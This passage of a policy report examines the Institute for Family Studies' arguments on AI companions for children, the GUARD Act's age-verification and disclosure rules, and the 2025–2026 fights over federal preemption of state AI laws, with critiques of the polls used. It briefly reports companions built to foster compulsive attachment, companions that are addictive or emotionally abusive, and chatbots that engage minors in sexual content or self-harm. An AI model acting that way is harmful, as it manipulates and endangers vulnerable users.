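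In May 2026 he made the case at length on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, arguing among other things that a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth. Children presumably learn to wait, to apologize and to notice what other people need by dealing with parents who get tired and friends who get bored, and a chatbot that never tires doesn't require them to do any of this.

The other half of the argument comes from Catholic social teaching, which Toscano also discussed. It holds that the family has its own work, which larger institutions should support and not take over. A chatbot could therefore comfort a child skillfully and still be a problem, because comforting the child is the parents' job. Studies of how children feel after talking to a chatbot can't settle this part of the argument. Someone outside the tradition might reply that teachers, grandparents and books also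 do things parents could do without being considered rivals.

Toscano seems to answer that a teacher doesn't profit from a child's attachment. In Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, he says companies design companions to nudge users toward "increased time usage and compulsive attachment". This argument rests on business incentives, so it would be weaker against a company that charged a flat fee and capped daily use.

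Researchers can study whether chatbots crowd out other people or stunt children's growth, but so far they know more about how many people use companions than about the effects. *Virtual Valentines* (2025), from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, reports that 19 percent of American adults had chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner. Less than a year earlier, only 1 percent of IFS's younger sample had said they had an AI friend. The gap probably comes mostly from the different questions, because trying a chatbot once is very different from having one as a friend.

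Bailey and Toscano cite the advocacy group Common Sense's finding that a third of teenagers have discussed an important matter with an AI companion instead of a person. Point of View reports that 42 percent of high-school students have used AI for companionship or know someone who has. Including students who only know a user inflates that figure, since 20 classmates of a single user may all answer yes.

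The closest test of the marriage argument is a 2026 study by IFS, Brigham Young University and the Wheatley Institute of people aged 18 to 30 in committed relationships. The Institute for Family Studies' *Study Reveals AI Romantic Companions Impact on Young Adults' Relationships* (2026) reports that 15 percent regularly used AI romantic companions, and that 69 percent of those users wanted to hide from their partners how much they used them. Frequent users had less stable relationships and communicated less well with their partners. The secrecy is hard to explain if the use is harmless fun. But the study found only a correlation, so it can't show whether the companions harmed these relationships or people in unhappy relationships sought out companions.

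Developmental psychology provides some evidence about small children. Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) describes the concerns of Dana Suskind, a physician who studies early childhood, about toys that hold conversations. She draws on the psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, which holds that children's brains are primed to learn through social interaction. Babies, for instance, learn language much better from a live person than from a recording. Suskind worries that a talking toy might trigger this social learning when television could not. If it does, a child might learn a good deal from the toy as well as become attached to it, so the hypothesis gives some support to both sides.

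In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the law professor Huntington writes that companions may reduce loneliness, help students learn and support people who can't get mental health treatment. They also let people talk without being judged. A student who is embarrassed to keep asking the same question needs the patience that Toscano distrusts. But Huntington also warns that companions can be addictive and emotionally abusive, and that therapy chatbots may do more harm than good.

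### The GUARD Act

IFS doesn't appear to have published a model bill on AI chatbots. The SAFE CHAT Act is easy to mistake for one because it belongs to the EPPC, which often works with IFS. In Congress, IFS has supported the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) in October 2025.

As Hawley first wrote it, the bill would have made everyone who used any chatbot open an account and prove their age. The Judiciary Committee limited both duties to AI companions. Its version appears in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). A chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user and also does at least one of the following:

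- It persistently expresses affection or attachment toward the user, or takes part in exchanges in which the user discloses emotions.
- It keeps up a persistent identity or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Minors could not use companions, and a company would have to establish with "reasonable certainty" that each user is an adult. It could use a government ID, a bank's records, or age information from an app store or operating system if that information came from a verified ID. A typed birth date would not be enough. The app store laws that IFS campaigned for could therefore provide some of the age information companies need. On the day the law took effect, companies would freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed the check, and they would have to recheck users periodically.

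The bill would require all chatbots, companions or not, to tell users at the start of each conversation that they are not human. It would also bar them from posing as a therapist or any other licensed professional, a ban that covers one of the three roles on Toscano's list. The bill would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill or injure themselves. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000, and breaking the age rules would carry a civil penalty of the same size.

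Only the federal attorney general could seek those civil penalties, while state attorneys general could go to court to stop violations. The bill would give families no private right of action, though that has been a main means of enforcement in the laws IFS helped write. In a September 2025 IFS poll reported by Point of View, 90 percent of Americans wanted families to be able to sue AI companies whose products contribute to harming a child. The bill would leave state laws in place if they protect users at least as well.

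The committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports the vote as 22 to 0. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 11, and no floor vote seems to have followed. Other bills are competing with it. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment". In August, another Senate panel advanced four children's safety proposals, some of them covering chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. These proposals conflict with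 a House package that several senators called "toothless". By mid-September, Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November election, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### Useful tools and parents' choices

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, thinks legislators are repeating the mistakes they made with social media. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks and blanket bans protect children poorly and cut them off from useful tools. She prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

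Hawley replies that his bill doesn't ban chatbots. In IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, he calls it "very modest" and says companies could still offer children age-appropriate products for learning and leisure. He is right about a plain homework helper, which minors could use without opening an account. His reply is less convincing for a general assistant like ChatGPT. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about a breakup and it answers warmly, it might meet the first half of the committee's definition. A cautious company could check every user's age, or make its chatbot brush off anyone who seems upset and hasn't passed a check. The second option might be worse for some teenagers than the product they have now.

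The First Amendment could matter less here than it did for social media. Thayer, now also at the America First Policy Institute, told Medill (2026) that AI companies have a "diluted" speech interest in what their chatbots produce. A May 2025 ruling in the Setzer case gives him some support. A federal judge in Florida let the mother's lawsuit proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But that was an early ruling in a suit for damages, and a ban would also affect what teenagers may say and hear.

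The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that parents could not opt their children out of the GUARD Act's ban. A parent who thinks a companion would help a shy or autistic child could approve it under IFS's app store bill, but would have no say under the GUARD Act. Supporters can answer that parents can't consent to a shop selling their child cigarettes either, and the comparison is fair if Toscano is right that companions are harmful in themselves. But the evidence against companions is much weaker than that against cigarettes. IFS's own family impact assessment would cover whether a measure strengthens or erodes parents' authority. The GUARD Act would do some of each, since it would support parents who want to refuse companions and overrule those who would allow them.

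## The fight to keep state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

The GUARD Act would let states keep stronger laws on AI companions. Several other federal proposals would have taken that power away, and since 2025 IFS has devoted much of its AI work to stopping them.

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Senators later softened it so that states could still regulate AI, but those that did would lose federal money for broadband and for adopting AI. Supporters argued that America had to develop AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of China, and that Congress would eventually write national rules anyway.

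The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* lists some of the state laws IFS expected the moratorium to block. They included a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from pushing advertisements on users, rules requiring AI companions to disclose that they aren't human, and many bans on pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or videos of real people.

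IFS signed letters, published editorials and ran a poll. On July 1, Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, also voted to remove it, so the margin overstates how many senators disliked the idea.

Toscano told Bullivant that Blackburn and Hawley were the foundation of the 99 votes. He also thanked three people at Heritage whose analyses of the bill he considered crucial, among them Cochrane, who joined IFS the next year. He described IFS's own part as "public education". Outside writers have mostly cited IFS for its polls, and there is little evidence that it changed any senator's vote.

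### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that November, circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. IFS released another poll within days. The leaders dropped the idea in early December, but by then the White House was preparing an executive order.

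On December 5, IFS and its allies wrote to Trump asking him not to sign it. IFS described the group as "several dozen" organizations, but the letter in IFS's *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025) has 22 signatories. They range from the Center for Arizona Policy, a social-conservative group, to Common Sense Media and the lobbying arm of the American Psychological Association. The signatories accepted Trump's concern that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation. They objected that blocking state laws before Congress had passed strong federal ones would leave children protected by neither.

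Trump signed the order on December 11. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Maria Baer, who writes for IFS, and Wilcox responded in the Utah newspaper Deseret News (2026) that tech-friendly Republicans in Washington could sideline their party on a popular issue.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a federal lawsuit can have much the same effect as repeal. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how the Justice Department intervened against Colorado's AI act, which regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring and housing. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later a court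 blocked enforcement entirely. Colorado's legislators then moved to replace the act with a narrower one.

### What the polls asked

IFS's favorite statistic in this fight is that voters opposed blocking state AI regulation by 3 to 1. On June 18, 2025, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Fifty-five percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent weren't sure. Among voters aged 18 to 34, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 7 to 1.

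The question described the original moratorium accurately but gave no reason for it. It didn't mention China, the cost of conflicting laws or the possibility of federal rules, and "block" is a rather hostile verb. A poll for Common Sense Media, which also opposed the moratorium, used "preempt" and mentioned the budget bill. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59 percent of respondents opposed the moratorium, including Republicans by 50 percent to 31. The overall opposition therefore probably doesn't depend on the word "block".

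Surveys not run by campaigners also find that the public wants more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still backed five proposals for federal regulation. Neither result directly measures views on preemption, since a person can want strict federal rules and no state ones.

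The 7 to 1 figure is much less reliable because probably fewer than 200 of the 763 voters surveyed were under 35. If 150 were, and 8 percent of them supported the moratorium, that would be 12 people, and another 12 supporters would have halved the ratio. When YouGov asked about the defense bill in November, the same age group was opposed, 61 percent to 22 percent, which is less than 3 to 1.

In response to the November question, 57 percent opposed adding the measure to "a military spending bill" and 19 percent were in favor. Some people may have objected to the maneuver more than to preemption. Among Trump voters, 43 percent were opposed, 25 percent were in favor and 32 percent were unsure, although the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* claims "majorities across parties".

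IFS also cites a 9-to-1 margin from a September 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. The institute's *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* prints the full question, in which respondents chose which of two goals Congress should put first. Ninety percent chose protecting children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" over preventing state laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth".

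The result is unsurprising. Congress can both protect children and pass a single national law, so even someone who strongly favored a national law might have put children first. IFS still counts this survey among those showing opposition to preemption.

A better test came in January 2026, when *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026) reported a survey of almost 6,200 voters by a different polling company. Sixty-two percent said states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. Each respondent also considered an imaginary candidate for Congress, with a randomly assigned party and position on AI, and said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone concede that people often misjudge what would change their vote, but random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair.

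Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state regulation. Republicans in the states Trump won most easily turned against Republican candidates who took that position, while those in Democratic states favored them. This finding is less dramatic than the 3 to 1 result, but it may be more useful to a Republican senator from a state Trump won easily, such as Louisiana.

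### Utah's HB 286

IFS soon had a chance to use the survey in Utah, where more than 500 voters had taken it. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, had introduced HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, assess the risks of new models and report safety incidents to the state. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Deseret News reported penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

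On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called HB 286 "an unfixable bill" without explaining why. An opinion article in Deseret News, which IFS also posted on its own site, accused the administration of breaking its promise to leave child safety laws alone. That promise is clearer in public statements by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, than in the December order. The order's child safety exception applies to the federal law that the White House would propose to Congress, and doesn't bar officials from lobbying against a state bill.

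The article cites IFS's finding that more than 70 percent of Utah voters want AI companies held liable for serious harm. This is indirect evidence of support for HB 286, which was mainly about disclosure. Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that favor AI safety laws, commissioned a poll on the bill itself, in which more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported each part.

Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader in Utah's Senate, had a more specific objection than the White House. He thought the state should regulate what AI products do to people but not how companies develop them. The House majority leader set HB 286 aside, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). While HB 286 was stalled, the House passed Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which would require them to remind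 minors every hour that they aren't talking to a human, News From The States reported. This suggests the fight was mostly over rules for the big developers.

IFS's documented role in HB 286 was to supply poll numbers and publicize the argument, much less than it did for Utah's laws on social media and app stores. It doesn't seem to have drafted the bill or testified for it. The newsletter Model Republic used IFS's 90 percent figure from September 2025 to defend the bill.

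### The Alliance for a Better Future

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework for a national AI law, which would protect children in some ways and override state regulation. Three days later, IFS, Heritage, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and other conservative groups launched a coalition called the Alliance for a Better Future. The coalition planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising in Washington and the states, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

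Janet Kelly runs the Alliance. Brad Littlejohn chairs its policy council, on which IFS has a seat, according to the Daily Signal. Littlejohn helped write the *First Things* manifesto and has since moved to the think tank American Compass. The Alliance gives the movement money for a long campaign, which IFS lacked in 2025. It also makes IFS's influence harder to measure, since several groups with the same aims now work through one organization.

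### A patchwork or a consensus?

Sacks defended the White House framework by saying that fifty states were going in fifty directions and citing 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures that year. IFS replied in April 2026 with a memo, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), which points out that most bills never become law. In 2025, legislators introduced 1,136 AI-related bills and enacted 136 of them, or 12 percent.

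Hayden also examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, or 12 percent, regulate developers, who build AI systems, or deployers, who use them. Those 33 laws come from 12 states. Many of the other laws fund university programs, set up task forces or make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes.

This is a good answer to the figure of 1,200, but the number of states is a poor measure of the burden on a company. More than a quarter of Americans live in California, New York and Texas, which all have rules for chatbots. The number of laws is also growing quickly. Hayden cites a separate count by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, in which 26 of the laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. If the two counts used similar definitions, about four-fifths of Hayden's 33 laws passed in a single year.

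Hayden also argues that the state laws show a "growing consensus" among Americans, who want inquiry, humanity, transparency, safety and accountability. But companies have to follow specific rules, and these differ by state. Hayden notes that states define "high risk" AI differently, so the same hiring software might count as high-risk in one state and not in another. California, New Hampshire and Texas all have special protections for minors who use chatbots. California's and New Hampshire's chatbot laws don't require companies to check ages, but Texas requires checks on sites with tools for making sexual material harmful to minors. Enforcement also varies, with New Hampshire allowing its attorney general to sue and California allowing injured people to bring their own lawsuits over companion chatbots.

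State laws on AI discrimination differ in substance. Colorado's original act required companies to reduce the risk of discrimination by algorithms. Texas bans using AI to discriminate intentionally, but a worse outcome for one group isn't enough to prove intent. Montana created a "right to compute", which limits the government's power to restrict the use of computers and AI. Hayden describes the Montana law in the memo, but his list of what Americans want doesn't reflect it.

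He admits that lobbying shapes legislation and that passing a law doesn't prove voters wanted exactly that law, but he still thinks the laws reflect public preferences "to some meaningful degree". That is reasonable, and the agreement on sexual deepfakes looks real. But most of the evidence for consensus comes from laws that place no duties on AI companies, and the dispute with the White House is about the laws that do.

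### How much preemption IFS would accept

Supporters of one national rule have arguments that don't depend on Sacks's numbers. AI companies usually offer the same model everywhere, so a strict law in New York can change what people in Utah get, even though they can't vote in New York. Conflicting rules are hardest on small companies with few lawyers. The White House also says that slower development would help China. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's act, said he would prefer a federal framework.

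IFS's best reply is that Congress keeps failing to write a federal AI law. Before the Senate vote in 2025, Blackburn told her colleagues that they had shown they couldn't legislate on emerging technology, while the states had passed laws. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with any federal protection.

Hayden accepts preemption in principle and calls it "a normal component of American life". His model is Blackburn's own proposal for a national AI law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) publicized a letter asking for a similar federal "floor" that states could build on. But almost any AI law can be described as protecting consumers, so a company could meet the federal standard and still face fifty stronger ones. This version would therefore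 give the industry little of the uniformity it wants.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) proposed a compromise in June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal rules on transparency and audits with a three-year preemption of certain state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Within two weeks, more than 130 unions and civil society groups asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

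Press reports that month described another possible deal, in which technology companies would support a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption. The deal would have been awkward for IFS, which has campaigned for online safety laws and against broad preemption. Free-market critics didn't like it either. The R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* calls it a bad deal, although one of its two authors, Adam Thierer, had promoted a pause on state AI laws before Congress took up the idea.

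Since the November 2026 elections, pressure in Congress has been for more regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new law should be light, partly because it would have to survive Trump's veto. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compared three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, including a new bill from Trahan. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.
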